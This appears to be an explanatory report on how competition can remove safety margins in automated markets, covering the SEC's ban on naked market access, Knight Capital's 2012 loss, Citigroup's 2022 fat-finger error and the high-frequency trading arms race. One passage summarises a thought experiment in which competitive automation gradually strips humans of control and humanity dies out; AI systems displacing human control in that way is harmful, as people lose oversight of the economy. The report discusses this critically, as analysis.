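# Evidence from automated markets on competition and the loss of safety margins

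## What a safety margin is and how competition can remove it

In many markets, software now does work that people once did. It sends orders to stock exchanges, sets prices for shops and bids for advertising space, often faster than anyone could follow. The firms that run the software compete with one another, and some of what they do takes time or money without bringing in customers. For example, a broker tests each order before sending it, and a trading firm keeps cash in reserve against a bad day. These are safety margins, meaning checks, pauses, reserves, duties or valued qualities that are a burden to whoever maintains them but also protect others. Economists call the effect on others an externality, which is a harm or benefit to people outside the decision.

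Writers in economics, safety science and AI research have argued that competition can remove a safety margin that no participant wanted to lose. Each firm drops the margin for fear of losing business to rivals that drop it. Once all have dropped it, no firm has an advantage and everyone is less safe. This claim is narrower than the complaint that competition makes firms greedy, because it requires that the firms would rather have kept the margin. It can therefore be wrong in a particular case even if a margin disappeared and harm followed.

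### Three kinds of automated market

A stock exchange keeps an order book for each share, which is a list of standing offers to buy and sell. If the best buyer offers 10.00 and the best seller asks 10.02, the gap of 0.02 is the spread, and a trade takes place when somebody accepts one of the two prices. Exchanges commonly rank offers by price and then by time of arrival, so if two traders offer the same price, the earlier one trades first. Market makers stand ready to buy and to sell, and earn the spread. Most investors reach the exchange through a broker, who can run a pre-trade check, an automatic test of an order's size, price or credit, before passing the order on. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second, but that delay can be enough to lose the trade to an order that arrives first.

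A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends a seller's prices. The simplest kind follows a fixed rule, such as undercutting the cheapest rival by one per cent but never going below cost. Others estimate demand from past sales, or try different prices and settle on those that earned the most. Because sellers can look up each other's prices online at any hour, their algorithms end up responding to one another. Buyers here care about the price margin, the gap between a seller's price and its cost, which ordinary competition narrows to their benefit.

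An ad exchange is a marketplace that auctions space on a web page while the page loads. When a reader opens the page, the publisher's software sends the exchange a description of the space and usually some facts about the reader. The exchange forwards these to firms that bid for advertisers and collects their bids in a fraction of a second. The winner's ad then appears on the page. An exchange may charge the winner its own bid or, in a second-price auction, the runner-up's. Exchanges compete with each other for publishers and advertisers. The advertiser pays for all of this but seldom sees the page where its ad ran.

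### A game between two brokers

Suppose two brokers serve the same fast-trading clients, and each must decide whether to keep its pre-trade check. The figures are invented and show each broker's earnings net of expected accident losses, so both brokers are taking the risk into account.

| | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the check** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 14 |
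| **A drops the check** | A earns 14, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

If B keeps its check, A earns 10 by keeping its own and 14 by dropping it. If B drops its check, A earns 5 by keeping and 7 by dropping. A therefore earns more by dropping the check whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both drop it, and each earns 7 instead of the 10 it would have earned if both had kept it. Neither wins clients from the other, and each firm's extra accident losses exceed its savings on the check by 3.

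A regulator could change these payoffs by charging a penalty *p* for dropping the check. Dropping alone would then earn 14 − *p*, which is less than 10 if *p* exceeds 4. Dropping alongside the other broker would earn 7 − *p*, which is less than 5 if *p* exceeds 2. With any penalty above 4, each broker therefore does better by keeping the check whatever the rival does, so both keep it and neither pays the penalty. With a penalty of 3, each broker would keep the check if the other dropped it and drop it if the other kept it, so the likely outcome is one broker with a check and one without. The penalty must also apply to both brokers, because if it applies only to A, then A keeps the check and earns 5 while B drops it and earns 14. A uniform rule is a requirement that binds all competitors at once, so that none loses business by obeying it.

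Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described it in terms of externalities: each player has a choice that is better for that player whatever the other does, but it hurts the other by more than the player gains. A broker that drops its check gains 4 or 2, and its rival loses 5 or 7.

Schelling's title refers to ice hockey players, who went without helmets even after a player named Teddy Green took a stick in the brain. One player told *Newsweek* in 1969 that he didn't wear a helmet because the others didn't, but that if the league required helmets, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind." According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players who skate bareheaded by choice almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret. The vote shows what players want for everybody, which can't be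 inferred from their own choice to skate bareheaded. Many players thought a helmet would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but *Newsweek* also reported vanity and fear of ridicule as reasons for not wearing one.

With more than two players, an agreement among only some of them can sometimes work. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by all restraining themselves than they would if nobody did, even while outsiders free-ride. For the two brokers, *k* is 2, so both must take part. In a market of fifty firms, *k* might be thirty. A voluntary code with thirty members could then leave them better off than having no code, though any one member would do better still by leaving.

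### Where the idea comes from

Safety science reached a similar idea without game theory. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the limit of safe operation. Managers push work away from economic failure, and workers, who prefer less effort, push it away from unacceptable workload. People constantly vary how they do their jobs, and these two pressures shift those variations toward the limit of safe operation. Layers of protection make the drift harder to notice, because breaching one of several defences has no visible effect and because the safety of one person's shortcut depends on shortcuts others have taken elsewhere. Rasmussen's example is the 1987 ferry disaster at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money in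 their own part of the business, and none could see how the savings combined.

Unlike the two brokers, most of the workers Rasmussen describes never decide to give up any safety margin; it shrinks through their ordinary work. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated this account and reproduced the drift, which suggests that the account is internally consistent, but not that any particular firm behaved that way. Rasmussen counts Chernobyl among the accidents that came from pressure for cost-effectiveness in a competitive environment. However, Chernobyl was a Soviet state plant without commercial rivals, so pressure to cut costs can evidently contribute to accidents even without competition.

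Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, gave the economic version. Suppose an owner values decent conduct and, as with most goods, buys more of it when rich. If a rival adopts a cheaper practice that people condemn, such as employing children, market prices fall and so does the owner's income. The owner is then less willing to pay for decent conduct, even without being greedy. Shleifer's remarks on corruption show that competition spreads such a practice when it gives a firm an advantage over its rivals. A bribe that lets an importer escape a larger tariff lowers costs, so honest importers must bribe too or lose their trade. But a bribe on top of the full tariff raises costs, so competition doesn't spread it, and the importer has good reason to complain.

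Shleifer was doubtful about the remedies because persuasion works best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and a government with weak powers of enforcement will probably fail to stop cost-cutting. He was still hopeful about the long run because, he argued, competition makes societies richer, and richer societies pay for better conduct.

Shleifer argued from examples, while Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to measure the effect. They used 45 online experiments, each designed independently by a different research team, with 18,123 participants in total. Each experiment compared people who were competing with people who were not. Competition worsened moral behaviour slightly, by about 0.09 of a standard deviation. The true effect varied considerably between designs, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, and in a few designs competition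 appeared to improve behaviour. Short online tasks are very different from the decisions of a firm facing bankruptcy, but the result is still a reason not to infer the loss of a safety margin from the presence of rivals alone.

The best-known popular version of this idea is *Meditations on Moloch*, a 2014 essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. In the passage at the centre of the Alignment Forum's *Moloch* entry, competitors find that they can gain an edge by sacrificing some other value. Those who do so prosper, while the rest die out. Eventually everyone is worse off, and their relative positions are roughly what they were at the start.

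*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner’s Dilemmas*, a later online essay, points out that this is more than two players making one choice. The refusers disappear, so the population changes even if nobody in it has a change of heart. The essay uses the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average. The brokers' figures will serve to illustrate it. In a large population of brokers who meet in random pairs, let *x* be the share that keep the check. A broker that keeps it earns 10*x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 + 5*x* on average, and one that drops it earns 14*x* + 7(1 − *x*) = 7 + 7*x*. The gap is 2 + 2*x* in favour of dropping, and the share that keep the check changes at the rate

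d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*)(2 + 2*x*).

This is negative for every mixed population, so a single broker without a check is enough to start a decline toward zero. The model leaves out a lot. According to the discussion beneath the essay, cooperation can survive if players remember earlier games or do not meet at random.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) applies the argument to AI. In its story, companies adopt software that does the work of managers, companies that automate less fall behind, and people gradually lose control of the economy until humanity dies out. Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks automating to keep up, and it ends the same way. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process," meaning a process that continues no matter which companies or machines perform the steps, so stopping any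 one of them is not enough. The story is a thought experiment and is not evidence that markets behave this way. Critch also notes that history includes races to the top and that competition probably works differently in different industries.

### When customers reward reliability

Economists usually reply to this that buyers value reliability as well as low prices. If buyers can observe reliability, a firm that reduces it loses customers, so competition protects the safety margin. The problem arises when buyers cannot observe it. Shapiro (1980), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, studied markets in which buyers learn a product's quality only after paying, which tempts sellers to lower it.

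Reputation can counter that temptation, and Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it will. The price must exceed cost by enough that a firm which cheats loses more in future profits than it gains from cheating. A broker that would gain 4 by dropping its check will keep the check if discovery would drive away clients worth more than 4 in today's money. Klein and Leffler recognised that this generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive one. A firm that earns almost nothing on each sale has little to lose when customers leave, so reputation is weakest as a safeguard where price competition is fiercest. Shleifer makes a similar point, that only firms with profits to spare can afford scruples.

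Competition can also remove a safety margin when customers prefer the laxer supplier. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers knew whether they had passed and went where passing was easier, but the dirtier air affected everybody. Visible quality protects a safety margin only when the people who choose the supplier are also the people the margin protects.

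### Four tests and the rival explanations

A case from the markets supports the claim only if it passes four tests:

1. A safety margin existed.
2. Firms removed it or thinned it.
3. Competitive pressure caused the removal.
4. The overall result was not what the participants would have chosen.

Causation is usually the hardest to establish. Good evidence would be that firms which kept the margin lost business, or that the margin shrank as the number of rivals grew. The best sign that participants prefer to keep the margin is support for a uniform rule among the firms it would bind, like the hockey players' secret vote. Preferences are harder to judge in the case of the emissions tests, because each driver wanted a pass, but drivers also breathe the air and might well have voted for strict tests for everyone.

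Other explanations can fit the same facts, the most ordinary being carelessness. A firm may lack a check because nobody thought of it or because an engineer made a mistake, and it would have lacked the check even as a monopolist. Carelessness is a reasonable suspicion wherever leaving out the check saved no time or money and won no clients. Deliberate profit-taking is harder to tell from competitive pressure, since the firm gains by dropping the check in both cases. The difference is what would have happened if the firm had kept the check. A firm under pressure would have lost ground to its rivals, like the broker who keeps the check and earns 5. A profit-taker could have kept the check and stayed comfortably in business, but preferred to earn 14.

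Competition sometimes removes a costly privilege. For example, a dealer with an exclusive right to quote prices may describe its wide spread as the cost of keeping the market orderly. If newcomers quote narrower spreads, investors trade more cheaply and the market stays orderly, then the exclusive right mainly protected the dealer. In other cases, the problem is too little competition. A firm can let quality slide when its customers have nowhere else to go, and sellers can keep prices high when their software has stopped undercutting one another. In such markets, a rule that shelters firms from their rivals would make things worse.

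## Brokers that skipped risk checks to save time

Around 2009, some American brokers let their fastest customers send orders to the stock exchanges without any pre-trade check, because checking took time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share trading, ended the practice with a rule adopted in November 2010. In explaining the rule, the SEC (2010) wrote that competition could push even unwilling brokers to drop their checks. This is an unusually direct official statement of the argument in the two-broker game, but the SEC had less evidence for it than one might expect.

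### How naked access worked

A US stock exchange accepts orders only from its members, which must be registered brokers. Each broker's orders carry its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier. A hedge fund or trading firm that is not a member has to use a broker's identifier. In the ordinary arrangement, called direct market access, the customer's orders pass through the broker's systems, which can check them before they reach the exchange. Under sponsored access, the orders bypass those systems and go straight to the exchange, sometimes through an outside technology company. Sponsored access with no pre-trade checks is called naked or unfiltered access.

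The customer's software, often running on a server next to the exchange's computers, sent a naked order directly to the exchange under the broker's identifier. The exchange treated the order as the broker's own and matched it if it could. The broker had no means of stopping the order, and it might not know what its customer was doing until it received a report of completed trades. The SEC understood that some brokers simply relied on their customers' assurances that suitable controls were in place.

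Customers wanted this mainly for speed. It also let them keep their trading strategies more private and, by trading under a shared identifier, reach the volume at which exchanges gave discounts. In *Land of Sponsored Access*, Sang Lee of the research firm Aite Group put the average time for a set of pre-trade checks at about 125 microseconds (millionths of a second) and compared the total delay under each arrangement.

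| Arrangement | Route of the order | Typical delay, from Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct market access | Through the broker's systems | 4,000 to 8,000 microseconds |
| Sponsored access with checks, server beside the exchange | Straight to the exchange after automatic checks | 550 to 750 microseconds |
| Naked access | Straight to the exchange | 250 to 350 microseconds |

Naked access, which skipped the broker's risk checks, was 300 to 400 microseconds faster than access with the checks. The checks took 125 microseconds, so other differences in equipment must account for some of the gap.

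### The evidence that competition was to blame

The SEC reported that naked access made up an estimated 38 per cent of daily trading volume in US shares. It took this figure from a *Wall Street Journal* article, which had taken it from Aite Group. Lime Brokerage, which served fast traders and campaigned against naked access, gave the SEC a range of 10 to 38 per cent, so the SEC used the top of that range. Even 10 per cent of US share trading is a lot to leave unchecked, but the uncertainty matters because the pressure on a careful broker depends on how much business its less careful rivals are taking.

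To show how fast a fault could grow, the SEC described a hypothetical algorithm that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million in total. The real incidents that the SEC listed were smaller or less clearly connected to naked access. Google's shares briefly lost as much as 93 per cent of their value in September 2008 after a single market participant sent a flood of mistaken orders, but the SEC did not specify how that participant reached the exchange. The Southwest Securities case was more clearly connected. The firm announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million in 2009 after another broker that traded through it far exceeded its credit limits.

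The SEC made its claim about competition in only two sentences. It wrote that some brokers had declined to offer naked access because of the risks, but that without a ban they "could be compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer it. The SEC cited nothing to support this prediction. It named no broker that had given in and gave no figures on customers lost by those that refused.

People in the business provide better evidence. Lee wrote that access with checks often cost the customer more, which favoured brokers that offered access without them. A broker that kept its checks was therefore slower and often more expensive. Wedbush Securities, which would be bound by the SEC's proposed rule, gave the reasoning for a uniform rule in a letter to the agency. It recommended applying certain filters to all orders, "thereby eliminating the performance or speed differential."

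*Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, 2010) describes how MF Global, a futures broker, removed its trading limits to make trading faster. In February 2008, the firm lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader traded outside normal hours on a terminal meant for major customers' business. The trader's dishonesty caused the loss, but the limits might have kept it smaller.

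Some brokers said they kept their risk checks despite the competition. Goldman Sachs' *"Naked" Sponsored Access* stated that the bank let no customer reach an exchange without first using its pre-trade systems. Goldman could perhaps turn away a few fast traders without much harm to its business. Fast traders were Lime's main business, yet Lime Brokerage (2010) said that it had never allowed naked access in its ten years. Lime also reported that its newest system ran all the required checks in under 10 microseconds. Lime was advertising its own product, but if the figure is even roughly right, much of careful brokers' disadvantage came from slow software and could be fixed.

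The SEC also believed that most brokers with access to an exchange already had pre-trade controls. Its cost estimate for the rule used an example in which only 5 per cent of them would have to build a system from scratch. So a large share of trading may have gone through a small number of lax brokers while most of the industry kept its checks. Many of the brokers that kept their checks had no fast-trading customers to lose, which would explain why they felt no pressure to drop them. Competition on speed probably threatened the checks at brokers that served the fastest firms, but not all of those brokers had dropped them.

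The SEC received 47 letters on its proposal, and nearly all supported its general aim. Deutsche Bank agreed that uniform guidance was needed. This looks like the hockey players' vote for a helmet rule, but Lime and Goldman already ran the checks, so a ban on skipping them would cost the two firms little and would take an advantage away from their rivals. Lime said the SEC's decision validated the product it was already selling. Support for a rule is more convincing from firms that have dropped the checks and would have to restore them.

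### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC's answer was Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule. It makes naked access unlawful by requiring a broker to check every order before the order reaches an exchange, with controls that are under the broker's "direct and exclusive" command. The broker may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker, but it remains responsible for them. The main duties are these:

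- **Credit and capital limits.** The broker must set a limit for each customer and for its own trading, and reject any order that would exceed the limit.
- **Mistaken orders.** The broker must reject orders whose price or size is out of range, and orders that look like duplicates. The SEC's example of a typing mistake is an order to buy 2 shares at $2,000 that should have been for 2,000 shares at $2.
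- **Legal requirements.** The broker must block trades that the customer may not make, let only authorised people use the system, and see that its surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.
- **Review.** The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply.

A broker must measure a customer's exposure by orders sent, not trades completed, because a fast algorithm can build up an enormous position before the first trade reports come back. Some strategies cancel nearly all their orders, so the SEC let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to trade, provided they kept testing the models they used to set the discount. A broker can also split a customer's limit among exchanges. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 at each,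 but may not then use the unused part of one exchange's allowance to trade more at another.

The rule covers a broker's trading for itself as well as for customers, and it has no exemption for small firms. Before this, exchanges and industry bodies each had their own guidance. Nasdaq had gone further and won approval in January 2010 for a rule on customers' access to its market, but then postponed it until 360 days after the approval. An exchange that imposes a slow check on its own risks losing traders to other exchanges. The national rule removed that risk, whether or not it was Nasdaq's reason for the delay.

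### The objections and the costs

Most critics accepted that orders needed some checking but said this rule went too far. The Securities Traders Association of New York called it duplicative and costly, because it also covered ordinary brokerage that posed little risk. Several firms objected to the requirement for a certificate from the chief executive, since brokers already signed a similar one for an industry regulator.

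Some letters raised a more serious objection on behalf of small firms. According to these letters, naked access let small brokers offer the speed that big brokers got from their own connections, and pooling customers' orders let them earn the same discounts. One letter warned that the delay would make some small trading firms' algorithms useless and put them out of business. The SEC answered that the ban applied to large brokers too. Its staff had also heard from the industry that very few small brokers, if any, offered naked access to others.

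The two sides disagreed widely about the cost. The SEC's estimates come to an average of about $83,000 per broker to set up the controls and $82,000 a year to run them, or around $114 million and $113 million for all 1,375 brokers affected. Wedbush, although it favoured universal filters, expected suitable systems to cost a firm more than $2 million a year to buy. The estimates differed partly because the SEC assumed that most brokers needed only small changes, while the letters described firms that needed large ones.

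The SEC accepted that the rule would probably slow orders down, raise brokers' trading costs and reduce liquidity (the ease of buying or selling without moving the price). It also accepted that small brokers might merge or leave the market, giving customers less choice. It judged that preventing unchecked trading justified these effects. The five commissioners were unanimous, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*.

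Another worry emerged as the last provisions took effect in November 2011. *Market Access Rule Debated* (Flanagan, 2011) quoted the head of an automated investment firm who expected a two-tier market in which brokers traded fast and their customers traded slowly. The rule applied the same checks to both, but only customers' orders had to go through another firm's system. One letter to the SEC had predicted that some trading firms would register as brokers to avoid that step. Such a firm satisfies the rule by checking its own orders, so nobody outside the firm checks them before they reach the exchange.

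### Fewer checks inside the trading firms

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) summarised its researchers' interviews with more than 30 brokers, trading firms, exchanges, clearing houses and technology suppliers. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems also ran fewer pre-trade checks on some strategies than on others, and they said they did this to reduce latency. Unlike the SEC's prediction, this is the firms' own account of what they had done and why.

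Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms in the study, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one errant algorithm, as had two of the four clearing brokers and every exchange. One trading firm had two such incidents. It added more pre-trade checks after the first, but someone correcting the faulty code introduced a new bug that caused the second. A few firms said they could change old code and put it into live trading within minutes.

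The Chicago Fed spoke to only nine proprietary firms, in three cities, so two-thirds means six firms. Its *How Do Broker-Dealers/Futures Commission Merchants Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (2012) reports interviews with five brokers. These samples are too small to estimate how common errant algorithms were in the whole industry. The study also included futures, to which the SEC's rule does not apply. *How Do Exchanges Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan 2011), the part of the study on exchanges, was published in November 2011, so some of the interviews must have taken place before the SEC's rule was fully in force.

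The interviews only partly support the link with competition. Firms ran fewer checks on some strategies because they wanted speed, but the researchers found no clear pattern in the causes of the errant algorithms. Some brokers advertised how quickly they could check an order. The Chicago Fed saw a risk that others would weaken their checks to keep up, but it did not report that any had done so.

Some brokers ran no pre-trade checks of their own and relied entirely on the exchange's. This makes competitive sense, because a check at the exchange delays everyone there equally. But exchanges differed in how many checks they ran, and their checks did not stop every mistaken order. One exchange said it could spot an errant algorithm that moved prices sharply but could miss one that built up a position slowly. With several layers of protection, each firm can persuade itself that another layer will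 catch the mistake, a danger Rasmussen warned of in industrial safety.

Firms at every level of the business told the researchers they wanted regulators to set standards for risk controls and to check that firms met them. Some of these firms had cut their own risk checks, so their answer is better evidence of a preference for a uniform rule than Lime's or Goldman's support for the ban.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

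The most famous failure of pre-trade checks happened at Knight Capital, eight months after the SEC's rule took full effect. Knight was one of the largest brokers in the United States and handled about a tenth of all trading in listed shares. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with old software called Power Peg.

Knight's order router, a program named SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. Power Peg, a function within SMARS, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the counter, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely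 if anything switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight prepared for a programme for small investors' orders that the New York Stock Exchange was to launch on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. They reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once activated Power Peg to activate the new code. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one. Nobody else reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a review. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

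From about 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not set these messages up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server received 212 parent orders carrying the flag and began sending child orders without stopping.

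Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million closing these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices and others got better ones.

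Knight's staff tried to repair the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too, and the losses grew faster. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

Several checks could have limited the damage. The unwanted shares were collecting in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block an order. Its main risk monitor displayed positions after the trades were made, gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. SMARS also lacked a control to compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, which would have exposed the fault very quickly.

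The Chicago Fed suggested other controls that might have contained the loss, including a cap on the number of orders in a given period, limits on positions and losses, and a kill switch. A kill switch immediately stops some or all of a firm's trading, either automatically or when a person uses it. It need not slow down ordinary orders, so having one does little to hurt a firm that competes on speed. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for SMARS.

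### Competition or carelessness?

Competition for speed may have contributed to Knight's failure, though this is conjecture. A check at the last step before the exchange would have slowed orders, and a firm that sells fast trading might leave it out for that reason. Knight may also have been under pressure to be ready on time. The SEC had approved the New York Stock Exchange's programme only on 3 July, four weeks before it began, and a broker that missed the first day might have lost orders to its competitors.

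But the SEC did not find that Knight had skipped checks to gain speed or because of pressure from rivals. Its findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied when it settled the case, describe a series of oversights. Most of the missing precautions would not have delayed orders. A second technician could have reviewed the servers in the days before the launch, and Knight could have read the emails, deleted the old code or retested it in 2005, all without slowing its trading.

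Knight also wasn't saving money at other people's expense, since nearly all of the cost fell on Knight. It had been given a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems needed better protection against mistaken orders. By the tests set out earlier, carelessness is a much better explanation than competition.

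Knight also shows that a uniform rule cannot by itself ensure that a firm's controls are adequate. Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that Knight complied. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS went wrong. In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an accident and that he believed the controls were sound. Knight therefore fits neither option in the two-broker game, where a firm either keeps its check or drops it, because its managers sincerely thought they had kept the check when they had not fully done so.

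### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Ten years later, a similar mistake occurred in London when a trader at Citigroup Global Markets tried to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. According to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*, the trader typed the value of the basket into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

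According to The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*, the trader was able to override a pop-up alert without scrolling down to read the warnings. Citigroup's automatic controls then blocked $255 billion of the basket but let the other $189 billion through to an algorithm that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges.

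Two British regulators fined the firm in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority fined it £27.8 million. Its notice, as quoted in LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error* (2024), cited the lack of a hard block, a control that would have rejected the whole basket and that traders could not override. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed a further £33.9 million for failings from April 2018 to May 2022, including breaches of its rule on controls for algorithmic trading. This was the authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

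Competition on speed is an even less likely explanation here than at Knight. The algorithm was going to spread the sale over the whole day, so a check lasting several seconds would not have put Citigroup at a disadvantage. As in Knight's case, the rules already required effective controls, and the firm had some that worked and others that did not. Citigroup's pop-up also shows that a check may not protect anyone if the person it is meant to stop can dismiss it without reading it.

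### What the rule achieved

The best study of the rule's effects, *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021), deals with the cost of trading. It examined the final provision, which from November 2011 required brokers to check orders against credit and capital limits. The checks slowed orders and drove some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, as critics had predicted. But liquidity improved, although both the critics and the SEC had expected it to suffer.

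The reason is that market makers lost less money to the fastest traders. Suppose a market maker is offering to sell a share at 10.02 when news arrives that makes it worth 10.05. If a fast trader buys before the market maker can change its price, the market maker loses 0.03. Economists call this adverse selection, and market makers protect themselves against it with wider spreads, which all investors then pay. Once the checks had slowed the fastest traders, market makers had more time to update their prices. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that competition led market makers to pass the whole gain on to other traders as lower trading costs.

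This finding is good evidence that naked access harmed people outside the arrangement even when no algorithm went wrong. Some of the speed it gave customers was an advantage over market makers, and the investing public paid for that advantage through wider spreads. The finding also means that the firms that had to leave the market lost from the rule and would presumably have voted against it, so the ban was not in the interest of everyone it affected.

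The study measured trading costs, but the SEC's main purpose was to prevent accidents, and the evidence on accidents is much weaker. The SEC justified the rule with a handful of incidents and the observation that exchanges cancelled mistaken trades "with some regularity," so there was no firm baseline for a later comparison. A fall in cancelled trades after 2011 would not prove much either, because the SEC and the exchanges made other changes after the crash of May 2010. They introduced circuit breakers for individual shares and clarified the process for cancelling mistaken trades, and either change could have altered the numbers. Knight's loss shows that serious accidents remained possible under the rule, but not whether they became rarer.

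The rule therefore worked best against the problem that competition had created. It ended naked access, and investors seem to have gained from the slower pace. It was less effective against carelessness. An examiner can easily check whether a broker has a limit on an account, but it takes much more work to check whether the limit will stop an order when old code unexpectedly starts running. The SEC discovered the gaps in Knight's controls only after the firm had lost the money.

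In June 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed amendments to several trading rules, including Rule 15c3-5 and Rule 611, which governs how exchanges must treat better prices offered elsewhere. Rule 15c3-5 cites Rule 611 in its partial exemption for brokers that pass orders between exchanges, so a change to Rule 611 could require a matching edit to Rule 15c3-5 without weakening the ban on naked access.

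## The race for speed in stock trading

Brokers' checks on orders do not stop traders from racing to reach the exchange first, often to trade at an outdated price. A market maker keeps standing offers on several exchanges at once and needs a moment to correct them when news changes what a share is worth. That moment is a safety margin, because investors pay through wider spreads when faster traders reach the outdated offers before the market maker can correct them.

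This margin was unplanned. It existed on trading floors because no human could act on news within a thousandth of a second, and it shrank as firms bought faster equipment. Its loss resembles the gradual drift Rasmussen described more than a broker's decision to drop a check.

Latency arbitrage means trading against an outdated price before the trader who posted it can change it. The new information is public, so speed decides who profits. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, give the example of futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. When their price moves far enough in Chicago, traders race to trade at outdated prices for related funds and futures around the world. In a simpler case, a share trades on many exchanges, and when its price changes on one, traders race to trade at the old prices on the others.

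Firms spend heavily to win these races. They send signals by microwave, which travels faster through air than light does through glass fibre, and they rent space beside the exchanges' computers and even on the roofs above them. Traders commonly measured the race in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) around 2011, and in microseconds (millionths) and even nanoseconds (billionths) ten years later.

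### How investors pay for the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the problem to exchanges processing messages one at a time, in order of arrival, however small the gap between them. If several firms with identical equipment see the same news at once, one message still arrives first and its sender takes the whole profit. Every firm therefore has a reason to become slightly faster than the rest.

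In the model, everybody can see what a share is worth, and investors arrive at random to buy or sell one unit. Of the *N* firms that have paid for fast equipment, one acts as market maker and earns half the spread from each investor. The others wait for the share's value to jump. When it does, the market maker races to cancel its old price and the others race to trade at it. All *N* firms are equally likely to win, so the market maker loses (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time.

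Let *a* be the number of investors who arrive in a period, *h* half the spread, and *G* the expected gain per period from hitting outdated prices. The market maker earns *ah* − *G*(*N* − 1)/*N*, and each of the others earns *G*/*N*. Since any of the firms could take either role, the two amounts must be equal, which gives

*ah* = *G*.

The gain *G* is the number of jumps per period multiplied by the average profit on each, which is the size of the jump minus *h*. Jumps smaller than *h* count as zero because nobody profits from them. If fast equipment costs *c* per firm, firms keep joining until *G*/*N* falls to *c*. Then *Nc* = *G* = *ah*, so what investors pay in spreads equals what the firms spend on speed.

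Suppose 10 investors arrive in each period and the share's value jumps once, by 11 cents. The equation becomes 10*h* = 11 − *h*, so half the spread is 1 cent and the prize for trading at the old price is 10 cents. If speed costs 2 cents per firm, the prize covers the costs of five racers. The table shows their average results in cents.

| | From investors | From the race | Cost of speed | Profit |
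|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market maker** | 10 | −8 | −2 | 0 |
| **Each of the four other racers** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

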